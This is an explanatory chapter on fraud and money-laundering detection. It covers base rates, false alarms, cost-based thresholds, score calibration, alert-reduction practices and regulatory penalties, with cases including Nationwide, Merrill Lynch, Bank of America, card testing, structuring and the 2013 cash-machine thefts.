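### How rare fraud is

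British card fraud came to 5.7p for every £100 of card spending in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. In the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), it was 3.3 cents per €100 in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. The rate for American debit cards was much higher, at 17.6 cents per $100 in 2023, though the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* gives fraud figures only for larger issuers.

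A threshold applies to one payment at a time, so the fraud rate by number of payments matters more here. Holders of European cards made about 111 billion payments in 2024, and about 17 million were fraudulent, or 1 in 6,500. For remote payments, such as online purchases, the rate was about 1 in 1,500, not far from Stripe's 1 in 1,000. For bank transfers, it was about 1 in 50,000. UK Finance counts defrauded cards instead of payments, so its figures don't give a comparable rate.

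The size of a payment alone is a poor guide to fraud. The average fraudulent card payment in Europe was €76, about twice the average card payment, but the average fraudulent bank transfer was €2,155, less than half the average transfer. A bank that stopped its largest transfers would mostly delay businesses paying their bills.

These rates also understate how much fraud the systems screen, because they count only successful fraud. British banks stopped £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025 and failed to stop £595 million, so criminals attempted more than three times as much as they stole. Neither figure includes unreported fraud.

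### Why most alerts are false

Precision depends on the base rate b, the recall r and the false-alarm rate f, which is the share of honest payments that the system flags. Flagged frauds make up b × r of all payments, and flagged honest payments make up (1 − b) × f, so

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a bank screens 10 million payments a day and 5,000 of them are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.05%. It can choose between two thresholds:

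| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Frauds flagged | 4,000 | 2,750 |
| False alarms | 99,950 | 9,995 |
| Precision | 3.8% | 21.6% |
| Frauds missed | 1,000 | 2,250 |

Honest payments so outnumber fraudulent ones that a 1% false-alarm rate flags 20 times as many honest payments as there are frauds. The strict threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but lets 1,250 more frauds through. Even if fraud were three times as common, the loose threshold's precision would rise only to 10.7%.

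Axelsson made this argument about attacks on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that flagged all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. If it flagged 70% of the intruders' records at the same false-alarm rate, precision would fall only to 58%. Precision therefore depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on recall. Axelsson had to guess how common intrusions were, whereas payment companies have measured fraud rates, so his argument is better supported for payment fraud than for network intrusions.

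The table below applies the loose threshold's recall and false-alarm rate to different kinds of payment. Dual-message networks include Visa and Mastercard. Customers load prepaid cards with money before using them.

| Payments | Frauds per million | Precision | False alarms per fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| European bank transfers | 20 | 0.16% | 625 |
| European cards, all payments | 150 | 1.2% | 83 |
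| European cards, remote payments | 680 | 5.2% | 18 |
| US debit cards, dual-message networks | 1,200 | 8.8% | 10 |
| US prepaid cards | 11,200 | 48% | 1 |

A detector that works tolerably on American prepaid cards would be useless on European bank transfers, even if it could tell fraud from honest payments equally well in both.

Adding detectors also adds false alarms, as in the earlier example of a bank that tracks 200 measures of rarity. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, seven detectors that were each allowed a 10% false-alarm rate together sent 47% of events to review.

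### Weighing a false alarm against a missed fraud

Choosing between thresholds requires putting a price on each kind of mistake. Let C be the cost of stopping an honest payment, L the loss from a missed fraud, and p the probability that a particular payment is fraudulent. Stopping the payment has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and allowing it has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping is cheaper when

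p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version of this rule, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula to computer security alerts. If C is £10 and L is £200, the cut-off is 10/210, or 4.8%, so the bank should stop some payments that are 95% likely to be honest.

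At these prices, the strict threshold costs the bank about £550,000 a day, mostly in missed fraud. The loose one costs £1.2 million, mostly in false alarms. Switching the system off would cost £1 million, so the loose threshold is worse than no screening, as long as fraudsters don't respond by attempting more fraud.

The loose threshold does badly because it flags 91,205 payments that the strict one doesn't, and only 1.4% of them are fraudulent, well below the 4.8% cut-off. Flagging them would be worthwhile only if a missed fraud cost about 72 times as much as a false alarm.

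A bank that sensibly chose the strict threshold would miss 2,250 frauds a day, or about 820,000 a year. If only one in 100,000 of those misses looked absurd to a person, the bank would still have about eight absurd misses a year, and those would be the most likely to make the news.

The cut-off rises as frauds get smaller. UK Finance reports that the average loss per defrauded card fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. If C stays at £10 and L is the average loss, the cut-off rises from 2.4% to 6%. Criminals who take less from each card therefore face a more lenient threshold. For a £7 charge, the cut-off is 59%. A model trained on disputes would have scored the FTC's micro-charges at about 6%, so a bank that weighed each charge separately would have had no reason to stop them.

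### One cut-off for £200 and £26 million

A single threshold on the score treats every missed fraud as equally expensive. *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed security design for banks, sets its threshold by counting each missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false alarm, whatever the amount. The paper presents this ratio as an experimental assumption, not an estimate of real costs.

If L is £26 million and C is still £10, the threshold falls to about one in 2.6 million. Suppose a model gives a £200 payment and a £26 million payment the same score of 2%. A bank that uses a 4.8% threshold for both will allow both. It is right to allow the £200 payment, because the expected loss is £4 and stopping it has an expected cost of £9.80. Stopping the £26 million payment has the same expected cost, but allowing it has an expected loss of £520,000.

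People who say that somebody should have checked a £26 million payment may be reacting to the amount at stake as much as to the probability of fraud. A fraud score measures only the probability, so even a perfectly accurate score can rank a huge payment equally with a trivial one, or leave both out of the review queue.

Suppose a bank gets 100 payments a day above £1 million into personal accounts, and a phone call about each costs £10. The calls would cost £1,000 a day, so preventing one £26 million loss would pay for 71 years of calls.

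*FraudFox* (2026) replaces the single threshold with a boundary that depends on both the price of an order and its fraud score. It rejects the simpler rule of multiplying the two and stopping any order above a fixed limit. That rule can miss small, blatant frauds. For example, a £10 limit would let through a £7 charge that is 90% likely to be fraudulent, because the expected loss is £6.30. If annoying an honest customer costs £10, the 10% chance of doing so gives stopping the charge an expected cost of only £1.

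*FraudFox* also separates the cost of an investigation from the cost of annoying an honest customer, because the bank pays for an investigation whatever it finds. If an investigation costs c, annoying an honest customer costs f and the investigator is always right, investigating is worthwhile when

p > (c + f) / (L + f)

With c at £20 and f at £10, the cut-off for a £200 payment is 14%, three times what it was without the cost of investigation. For a £26 million payment, it is only about one in 870,000. The cost of human review therefore justifies ignoring many more ordinary payments, but hardly affects the case for examining very large ones.

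### What the costs really are

The figure of one in 2.6 million assumes that stopping a huge payment costs no more than stopping a small one. Elkan's own card example makes a different assumption. The bank loses $20 by refusing an honest customer, gains $20 by refusing a fraudster, and earns 2% of any honest payment it approves. For a payment of x dollars, the cut-off is then

(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

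This gives a cut-off of 9.8% for a $200 payment and levels off near 2% for very large ones. Under these costs, a $26 million payment with a score of 2% is a borderline case. The two cut-offs for a payment of that size differ by a factor of about 50,000, almost entirely because of what the bank loses by declining the payment.

Nationwide's position was closer to the lower cut-off. A bank that receives a transfer doesn't earn 2% on it, and it may be able to hold the money while it asks questions. If a day's delay costs the customer interest at 4% a year, C is about £2,850 on £26 million and the cut-off is about one in 9,000. The authorities recovered most of the money, and using only the £820,687 still missing as L raises the cut-off to about one in 290. The chance of fraud was very probably higher than that when millions of pounds in wage subsidies arrived in a nearly unused personal account.

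L also depends on whose losses the bank counts. US issuers bore 28.3% of debit card fraud losses in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve, while merchants bore about half and cardholders the rest. With C at $10, an issuer that counted only its own share of a $200 loss would use a cut-off of 15% instead of 4.8%. In Europe, customers bore about 85% of losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, so a bank there that counted only its own losses would use an even higher cut-off. British banks have a stronger incentive to stop scams in which criminals trick customers into sending money, because they must now reimburse many victims. They repaid 88% of eligible losses in the first year of the rules.

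Nationwide itself lost none of the £26 million, so if it had counted only its own losses, L would have been close to zero until the FCA fined it.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 5% of the payments with a score of 5% turn out to be fraudulent. Developers often undermine calibration by rebalancing the training data. They copy frauds, invent similar ones or discard honest payments to give the model a more even mix to learn from, and the model then greatly overestimates how common fraud is.

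Elkan shows how to correct for a change in the base rate. For a model trained on equal numbers of frauds and honest payments, the correction is

true odds = model's odds × b / (1 − b)

A score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. With a base rate of 0.05%, the true odds are about 1 to 20, a probability of 4.7%. This is just below the 4.8% cut-off, so the bank should allow the payment. If the bank applied the cut-off to the model's uncorrected scores, it would stop payments with only a 1 in 40,000 chance of being fraudulent.

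Researchers seldom check calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular method for creating artificial examples of a rare class, found that none of the 71 empirical studies it covered measured it. The review also cites evidence that rebalancing improved the trade-off between misses and false alarms no more than moving the threshold would have.

The damage may be repairable. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), adjusting the scores using separate data brought calibration roughly back to normal in every case. However, none of its five datasets was about payment fraud, and the SMOTE review cites simulations in which such repairs didn't always work. Even without rebalancing, rarity can inflate predicted probabilities. In the simulations in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025), the inflation grew as the rare class got rarer.

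A bank with one fixed threshold can often tolerate inflated scores. As long as riskier payments get higher scores, it can test different thresholds on past data and keep the one with the lowest cost, much as Elkan recommends for a type of model that ranks cases well but gives probabilities that are too extreme. This doesn't work when the threshold varies with the payment amount, because the bank then has to multiply the score by a sum of money, so an error in the score becomes an error in pounds. This may be one reason to keep a single threshold even though it doesn't account for payment size.

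Very low scores are the hardest to trust. If a leaf of a decision tree contains 2,000 past payments and no fraud, its score is 0%. The expected loss on a new payment in that leaf is then zero, even if the amount is £26 million. Elkan discusses a standard remedy, Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary fraud and one imaginary honest payment to each leaf. The score becomes 1/2,002, or 0.05%, and the expected loss on the £26 million becomes about £13,000, which is enough to justify a phone call.

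No bank could verify a score as low as one in 2.6 million for a £26 million payment into a nearly unused personal account. To be 95% confident that the fraud rate was below that level, it would need a record of nearly eight million similar payments without any fraud, and no bank has received that many. Even to confirm a rate below Elkan's 2%, it would need about 150 such payments without any fraud. Where checking requires only a phone call, the bank should therefore check every payment of this kind, whatever its score.

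## What false alarms cost and how institutions cut them

The examples so far assume that a false alarm costs £10, but some cost far more, and the bank often isn't the one that pays. Banks still have good reason to cut false alarms because each one takes staff time. However, every common way of cutting them also discards some real cases. Bank of America, the second-largest bank in the United States, agreed to a $1.2 billion penalty in October 2026 after years of failing to pass suspicious activity to its own investigators.

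### Who pays for each mistake

Bank of America has also paid for false alarms. Unemployment claims soared in 2020 because of the pandemic, and criminals filed false ones. The bank, which distributed state unemployment benefits, automatically and unlawfully froze customers' accounts, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of America racks up 225 million in fines*. Visbanking's *CFPB and OCC Fine BoA $225 Million* explains that, besides paying the fines, the bank had to give customers the money its fraud filters had wrongly withheld and compensate them for the financial harm they suffered in the meantime.

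Someone who can't pay the rent because a bank has frozen their benefits loses much more than £10. If the harm is £300 and a missed fraud costs £200, the cost rule from earlier raises the cut-off for freezing the account from 4.8% to 60%. A filter that is reasonable for online shopping can therefore be much too strict for benefits.

A false alarm in transaction monitoring can lead a bank to close an innocent customer's account, and account closures have become a legal risk for banks. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) cites reports that federal prosecutors have subpoenaed the names of people whom banks allegedly "debanked" and the reasons for closing their accounts.

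The cost of a false alarm to a merchant depends mostly on the merchant's profit margin. Suppose a shop buys a laptop for £810 and sells it for £900. If it turns away an honest buyer who never returns, it loses £90 of profit. If it sells to a thief, the chargeback reverses the £900 payment and the shop loses the £810 it paid for the laptop. It should therefore refuse the order when the chance of fraud is above 10%.

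If another firm sells software for £900 and spends £90 to supply each copy, it loses £810 by turning away an honest buyer and £90 by selling to a thief, so its cut-off is a 90% chance of fraud. Dispute fees and the card networks' limits on disputes would lower this figure, but the firm can still sensibly accept orders that a laptop shop should refuse. This calculation leaves out any harm to the cardholder whose stolen details the thief is using.

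The number of staff needed to review alerts is easier to calculate. At the invented bank described earlier, with 10 million payments a day, the strict threshold flagged 12,745 payments and the loose one 103,950. If each alert takes ten minutes and a reviewer works seven and a half hours a day, the strict threshold requires about 280 reviewers and the loose one about 2,300. Asking customers to confirm payments by text message reduces the number of reviewers needed, but it shifts some of the work to customers.

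When a card system misses fraud, somebody usually loses money within weeks and complains. A bank that misses money laundering has no such loss and may even collect fees from the launderer. Any cost to the bank comes mostly from regulators, often years later.

These penalties have been growing. FinCEN's $80 million penalty against the broker Canaccord Genuity in March 2026 was a record for a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act, according to Gibson Dunn. Five months later, a $125 million penalty against UBS's brokerage, whose missing wires were discussed earlier, broke that record. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke sees the UBS case as a sign that institutions will face sharply higher penalties for repeated failures.

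### What each way of cutting alerts discards

Suppose a hypothetical bank's transaction monitoring raises 10,000 alerts a month, each about a different customer. Carefully investigating every alert would lead to 200 suspicious activity reports. A program gives each alert a risk score, and if the scoring works at all, alerts with higher scores should more often be real cases.

| Risk score | Alerts | Would lead to a report | Investigations per report |
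|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 500 | 100 | 5 |
| 20 to 39 | 1,500 | 60 | 25 |
| 10 to 19 | 3,000 | 30 | 100 |
| Below 10 | 5,000 | 10 | 500 |

If the bank investigates only alerts that score 20 or more, it avoids 80% of the work while still producing 80% of the reports. The 40 reports it loses each month are about activity that its monitoring had already flagged. Lowering the threshold to 10 would recover 30 of them but require 3,000 more investigations.

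Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage, relied on the parent bank's monitoring programme, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026). Software called Event Processor combined alerts into "Event Groups" and gave each group a risk score, and Merrill investigated only groups that scored at least 20. Its own analyses had shown by April 2020 that some lower-scoring groups would have led to suspicious activity reports, but the threshold stayed at 20 until December 2023.

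The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers, found that Merrill had failed to file hundreds of reports, covering hundreds of millions of dollars. The activity included large wires in round sums, cash transactions that looked like structuring, and transfers with no apparent lawful purpose. A person might well have found some of these odd, but investigators never saw them because of the score. Merrill settled in June 2026 without admitting or denying the findings. After lowering the threshold, Merrill and the bank reviewed groups they had never investigated and filed many reports.

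Almost any threshold has some reportable cases below it, so finding a few is weak evidence that the threshold is wrong. Merrill's delay is harder to defend, because it had evidence for more than three and a half years that it was discarding reportable activity.

Testing a threshold this way takes fairly little work. If the bank in the table investigates 300 randomly chosen alerts that score from 10 to 19, it can expect to find about three reportable cases, which suggests about 30 a month in the whole band. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to nearly 90. Finding the same number of cases among payments that triggered no rule would take a far larger sample.

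Grouping alerts helps investigators by putting related activity in one place, but it also discards some alerts, and which ones depends on how the system scores a group. Suppose the system adds up a fixed number of points for each rule a customer triggers, and investigators examine only totals of 20 or more. They would investigate a customer who triggers two dull rules worth 10 points each, but not one who triggers a single 15-point rule, even if the trigger was a £26 million payment into a nearly unused account.

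Averaging the scores in a group of alerts can let a few minor alerts hide a serious one. Using only the highest score avoids this but misses schemes that show up as many weak signs. A bank can instead add the scores and send any extreme event straight to an investigator, regardless of the group's total.

Some banks let software close alerts without a person seeing them. In May 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York. The bank's triage system had "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that it should have escalated, according to Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026). The bank's payment business had grown significantly since 2020, and its controls had not kept up. The bank neither admitted nor denied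 the findings.

Software that closes alerts automatically can be very accurate and still miss many reportable cases. Suppose it closes 9,500 of the 10,000 alerts in the table and is right about 99% of them. The other 1% is 95 reportable cases, nearly half of the 200. The bank would also record those 95 customers as cleared, which would add wrong labels to its training data. A bank that uses such software should have people reinvestigate a random sample of the closed alerts, because without that check the 99% figure is only an assumption.

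Suppressing repeats is more selective. Once an investigator has cleared a shop's regular cash deposits, for example, the system might raise no more alerts about them for 90 days. This saves the investigator from repeating the same work every month, but the deposits may grow in that time, and for some activity the repetition is itself suspicious. Nationwide's three-month rule led staff to close a valid report about Customer A, and some of the activity Merrill missed was in accounts that had already been reviewed. A safer design would end the suppression as soon as something changes, for example if the deposits double or the money goes to a new country.

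A bank can also investigate only as many alerts as its staff can handle, say the 100 highest-scoring each day. An alert that scores 60 might then be investigated on a quiet Tuesday but not in the week before Christmas. During a surge of fraud, the bank would discard more real cases than usual because it would still investigate only 100 alerts a day.

If a bank keeps the alerts its reviewers don't get to, it builds up a backlog. A team that receives 110 alerts a day and clears 100 will have 2,500 waiting after 250 working days, which is five weeks' work. Even a small shortage of staff can therefore make reports very late. At Shinhan Bank America, regulators found that a "chronically" understaffed department contributed to a sizeable backlog of alerts and to late reports, according to Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*.

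### Bank of America's missing investigations

In its December 2024 *Consent Order* against Bank of America, the OCC found that the bank had systemically failed to set appropriate thresholds for when alerts should lead to an investigation, and that it had not devoted enough resources to investigations. These failures probably made each other worse. A bank with too few investigators has an obvious reason to keep its thresholds high, although the OCC did not say this was Bank of America's reason. The bank neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings.

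Merrill used the same bank-wide monitoring programme, so its settlement adds some detail. The SEC found that Bank of America had also left the Event Processor threshold unchanged until December 2023. At least part of what the OCC criticised was therefore probably a threshold that the bank could have changed much earlier, given enough staff to handle the extra cases.

The 2024 order required the bank to document how it chose its thresholds, test them regularly and have an independent party validate them. The bank also had to tell its board about every case in which a bad threshold or missing data had kept suspicious activity from further review. Outside consultants had to test the monitoring system and review how the bank had used it.

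By October 2026 the bank had completed few of the significant steps needed, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), a news report on the regulator's announcement. More than a year after agreeing to the order, it was still failing to escalate potentially suspicious activity to investigators, a problem the OCC said the bank had known about for years. A gap in its monitoring had also let through possible trade-based money laundering, in which criminals move money by disguising it as payment for goods.

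FinCEN's $1.2 billion penalty, announced the same day, gives the bank credit for the OCC's $750 million, so the two amounts overlap. The bank admitted the facts in FinCEN's consent order, which covers January 2018 to July 2025. It also admitted that its violations were "willful", a term that in these civil cases includes reckless disregard and willful blindness. The government did not have to prove that anyone at the bank had a bad motive or knew the conduct was illegal.

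Bank of America failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions and reported more than $5 billion of suspicious activity late or not at all, according to *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion penalty over money laundering allegations* (Brown, 2026). Officials said the bank had put revenue first while limiting resources for compliance. TD Bank's flat budgets had a similar effect, but most of TD's payments never reached its monitoring system, whereas Bank of America often failed to act on what its system had found.

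Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* that Treasury investigators also found the bank relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from other institutions to identify suspicious activity. The bank left suspicious transactions uninvestigated for long periods and was slow to respond to concerns about customers who received money from unknown third parties. Some of that money may have come from drug trafficking. Key compliance staff lacked adequate training, so hiring more people might not have been enough.

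According to Brown, Bank of America replied that it had spent billions on technology and had thousands of staff working to stop financial crime. This may well be true and is compatible with the findings, because a bank with $2.7 trillion in assets can spend heavily and still have too few investigators for its alerts. Compliance officers at other banks took the case partly as a warning about relying on monitoring technology without investigators who have the power to act, according to Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance*.

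The $5 billion in known suspicious activity was at most about a quarter of 1% of what the bank monitored badly, assuming "trillions" means at least $2 trillion. Most of the extra alerts from better monitoring would therefore have been false alarms. The $5 billion figure may be too low, since it includes only activity that somebody eventually identified.

Underinvestment may still have been profitable after a record penalty. The $1.2 billion penalty works out to $160 million a year over the seven and a half years that FinCEN's order covers, enough to employ 1,600 investigators at $100,000 each. A bank that saved more than this by hiring too few people would still have profited, before counting the cost of repairs and the damage to its reputation. We don't know how much Bank of America saved. A bank making the same choice would also have to consider the chance that regulators never notice.

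Merrill's penalty was proportionally smaller. It paid $7.5 million over missed reports on at least $200 million of transactions, or less than 4 cents per dollar. Bank of America paid about 24 cents per dollar of the $5 billion.

Less than a week before the Bank of America penalties, the OCC fined American Express National Bank $350 million. The OCC cited a deficient compliance programme, late suspicious activity reports, and failures to identify customers and check their backgrounds (*OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M*, 2026). These failures could result from high thresholds, too few staff or something else, so the case is only weak evidence about alert reduction. It does show that a card company with every reason to stop card fraud can still neglect controls against money laundering.

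### The case for fewer alerts

Banks still have reason not to investigate every alert. A team has a fixed number of hours, so investigating a hopeless alert leaves less time for promising ones.

Suppose the bank in the table has 30 investigators, who together work 4,500 hours a month. They could spend 27 minutes on each of the 10,000 alerts, or two and a quarter hours on each of the 2,000 that score 20 or more. If investigators recognise 60% of reportable cases in the shorter time and 90% in the longer, investigating every alert would produce 120 reports, and investigating only the 2,000 would produce 144.

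By this estimate, the bank finds more crime by discarding 80% of its alerts. The result depends on how much the extra time helps. If the short investigations caught more than 72% of reportable cases, investigating every alert would be better. Few banks could know whether their short investigations catch that many without giving investigators the same cases under both the shorter and longer time limits.

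The calculation also treats all missed cases as equally hard to recognise. A reviewer should need very little time to spot an event that almost anyone would find absurd, which is a good argument for giving low-scoring alerts a brief look instead of none. At five minutes each, the 3,000 alerts that score from 10 to 19 would take 250 hours, under 6% of the team's time. The reviewer would miss most subtle cases but might notice the £26 million.

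US authorities have themselves criticised reporting that wastes time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described a shift from "the volume of paperwork" towards the ability to "stop illicit finance threats", according to a guide to the changing rules by BDO (2026), an accounting and advisory firm. Banks rarely get into trouble for filing too many reports, so those that fear penalties for missing one have an incentive to file doubtful reports, which then compete for police attention.

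FinCEN has begun to relax some of these expectations. A transaction near the $10,000 threshold for cash reports does not automatically require a suspicious activity report, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 year end developments in anti money laundering* (2026). The bank must still consider whether the customer is trying to avoid the cash report. A single deposit of $9,500 may not require a suspicious activity report, but the laptop thieves' daily deposits of $9,500 almost certainly would require one.

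The same guidance confirms that a bank that has filed a report doesn't need to separately review whether the activity is continuing. Skipping that review is reasonable if ordinary monitoring would catch any change. It is riskier at a bank that also suppresses repeat alerts, because nobody may be watching an account the bank has already found suspicious.

FinCEN also confirmed that banks don't have to document decisions not to file, although examiners' guidance had encouraged it and the OCC's 2024 order required it of Bank of America. Skipping this paperwork frees up time for investigations, but a record of why a bank cleared a case helps it later test its thresholds or find out why it missed something. A bank could reasonably stop writing up obvious false alarms and keep short notes on difficult cases.

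Penalties can discourage testing, too. Merrill's own analyses became part of the case against it, and a firm that never examined its low-scoring alerts would have produced no such evidence. Willful blindness is no defence under the Bank Secrecy Act, but managers may still hesitate to commission a study whose results they can't afford to act on. Regulators could reduce this problem by being more lenient with firms that test a threshold and promptly correct it.

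### FinCEN's proposed rule

On 7 April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would make banks' anti-money-laundering programmes focus more on high-risk customers and activity. The comment period closed on 9 June. By August, FinCEN had neither issued a final rule nor set a date for one, according to BDO. If it adopts the rule as proposed, institutions will have about 12 months to comply.

The proposal would require a bank to assess and document its money-laundering risks. The bank could then apply lighter checks to customers it can show are low-risk and use the time saved to check others. BDO expects that controls that ignore differences in risk will become harder to defend, and that examiners will care more about whether a programme works than how many reports the bank files.

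FinCEN would reserve enforcement and significant supervisory action for "significant or systemic" failures. Bank of America's failures would surely still qualify, since the OCC used the word "systemic" about its thresholds two years before the fine. A bank that tested its thresholds, accepted a few misses and recorded its reasons should have less to fear than it does now. This would reduce the pressure to file useless reports, though much depends on how examiners interpret "significant".

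The OCC and two other regulators issued a matching joint proposal that would require them to notify and consult FinCEN 30 days before taking significant supervisory action. The Federal Reserve left this step out of its own version, published in July. If both become final unchanged, whether FinCEN must be consulted beforehand will depend on which agency regulates the bank.

The main danger of lighter checks is that banks can be wrong about who is low-risk. NatWest cut Fowler Oldfield's risk rating to low during a clean-up of its records, just as the gold dealer began to deposit large amounts of cash. Nationwide rated Customer A as standard risk. A bank that reduces monitoring for customers it considers lower-risk needs some alerts that work regardless of the rating, because the lighter checks may ignore the very event that would prove the rating wrong.

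## How fraudsters learn what a system lets through

Unlike most things that statistical models predict, fraudsters react to the predictions. They learn something about the system from every approval or refusal. Even if they don't understand the model, repeating what works and dropping what doesn't gradually moves fraud to wherever the system is weakest.

Suppose criminals use ten methods equally often, and a bank catches 90% of the fraud committed by each of nine methods but only 10% by the tenth. Its overall recall is 82%. If the tenth method grows to half of all fraud, recall falls to 50%, and if criminals use only that method, recall falls to 10%. The model hasn't changed, and a validation report from before the shift would still show 82%.

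Fraudsters can learn what a system lets through without deliberately testing it. Customer A's account at Nationwide received 20 smaller furlough payments before the £26 million. The FCA doesn't allege that the earlier payments were tests, but each one that went unquestioned was evidence that the account was safe to use. Criminals also probe systems deliberately, sending trial payments to learn what gets through.

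### Testing and guessing card numbers

The best-documented kind of probing is card testing, where thieves make small payments to find out which stolen cards still work. In a related attack called enumeration, criminals use software to guess card numbers, expiry dates and security codes. Both attacks are mainly used to find usable cards, but the refusals also show criminals which attempts the system stops.

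VentureBeat's *How Visa is using generative AI to battle account fraud attacks* gives an older figure of $1.1 billion for losses from such attacks in a single year. Visa's recent figures are mostly percentage changes. Suspected guessing attacks rose 22% in the second half of 2024 compared with the previous six months, according to American Banker's *Visa threat report highlights NFC relay attack*. Losses from guessed cards were 16% lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026). In November, Visa (2026) announced that the volume of guessing from January to June 2026 was 35% higher than a year earlier and that losses were 21.4% lower, which implies that losses per attempt fell by about 42%.

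Some of this improvement may only be a delay. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) examined card data recovered from two criminal marketplaces and linked 85% to 93% of the accounts to guessing attacks at least 12 months earlier. Criminals had held the numbers back until victims and banks were paying less attention. Much of the loss in early 2026 could therefore come from attacks in 2025 or before, and the extra attempts in 2026 might not cause losses until 2027. But the two marketplaces may not be typical, because criminals who use card numbers immediately don't need to store them for sale.

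Visa's operations centre blocked three times as many guessing transactions in early 2026 as in the previous six months, according to *AI automates attacks against third-party payment providers* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. The volume of guessing grew much more slowly, so Visa was probably stopping a larger share of it. The increase in blocked transactions could also include more honest payments that looked like guesses.

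Stripe's results are easier to interpret because they include a starting rate. Its payments model raised the detection rate for card testing from 59% to 97%, according to *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with Stripe's Emily Sands. This is presumably the 64% improvement that Stripe reported for large businesses, since 97 is 64% more than 59. The share of tests that Stripe missed fell from 41% to 3%, a much more impressive change than readers might infer from the 64% figure.

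The 97% detection rate still depends on what Stripe counts as card testing. Card networks provide no labels for it, so Stripe had to develop its own labelling method. If that method overlooks some kind of testing, it doesn't count as a miss.

### Deposits just under a reporting limit

Criminals were adapting to bank controls long before online shopping. US banks have had to report large cash transactions since the 1970s, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid these reports, a practice called structuring. Structuring is probably the oldest form of such adaptation in modern bank monitoring. It doesn't require probing, because the $10,000 limit is public.

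Staying under the limit takes many deposits, which is itself unusual. The laptop thieves from the earlier example need 20 deposits of $9,500 to bank $190,000, and a rule that adds up a month's deposits catches them easily.

Banks can also look for unusual activity just below a public limit. Suppose a bank normally expects about 1,000 cash deposits a month between $9,000 and $10,000 but receives 1,500. It can be fairly confident that some customers are avoiding the limit, but a deposit picked at random from the 1,500 has only a one in three chance of being one of the extra 500. The bank needs each account's history to tell the customers apart, and some will have innocent reasons for staying under the limit, such as an insurance policy that covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises.

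Banks keep the thresholds for their own alerts confidential, so criminals have to learn them by experience or from an insider. Confidential thresholds are harder to avoid at first, but they can leak or become apparent over time if a bank never changes them.

### The cash-machine thefts of 2012 and 2013

On 19 and 20 February 2013, thieves took about $40 million from cash machines in 24 countries in roughly ten hours. They made about 36,000 withdrawals, or about one every second. Two months earlier, the same organisation had taken about $5 million in more than 4,500 withdrawals across some 20 countries. These figures come from *Eight Members Of New York Cell Of Cybercrime Organization Indicted*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York.

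Both thefts used prepaid debit cards, which normally hold a limited sum, such as somebody's wages or disaster aid. RAKBANK in the United Arab Emirates issued the cards used in the first theft, and the Bank of Muscat in Oman issued those used in the second. Prosecutors said hackers spent months breaking into the companies that processed the cards' transactions. The hackers then raised the balances and effectively removed the withdrawal limits, and associates around the world took out the cash.

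A withdrawal limit is one of the hard limits that work whatever score a model gives. In simplified form, the system approves a withdrawal if

withdrawal ≤ balance, and total withdrawn today ≤ daily limit

The thieves had changed both the balance and the daily limit, so the check could work as designed and still approve every withdrawal. Ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed this weakness, because the day before the attack, the system would have refused a withdrawal over the limit.

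The individual withdrawals were fairly ordinary, averaging about $1,100 worldwide. In the December theft, the New York group took nearly $400,000 in about 750 withdrawals, or about $530 each, at more than 140 locations in two hours and 25 minutes. In February it took about $2.4 million in nearly 3,000 withdrawals, an average of $800. A reviewer who saw one $800 withdrawal in Manhattan would have had little reason to object.

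Adding up the withdrawals on each card would have made the theft obvious. Even if the thieves had used 1,000 cards in February, they would have taken an average of $40,000 from each through 36 withdrawals in ten hours, which nobody does with a prepaid wage card.

The hackers also kept their access to the processors' systems during the thefts to watch the withdrawals, which gave them far better information than probing from outside. The December theft showed that the method worked, and the hackers stole eight times as much in February, though prosecutors didn't describe the first theft as a rehearsal.

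The charges against the New York group were allegations when prosecutors announced them. The main organiser, Ercan Findikoglu, pleaded guilty in 2016. He received eight years in prison for leading three attacks between 2011 and 2013 that caused more than $55 million in losses, according to the same office's *Leader Of Three Worldwide Cyberattacks Sentenced To 8 Years*.

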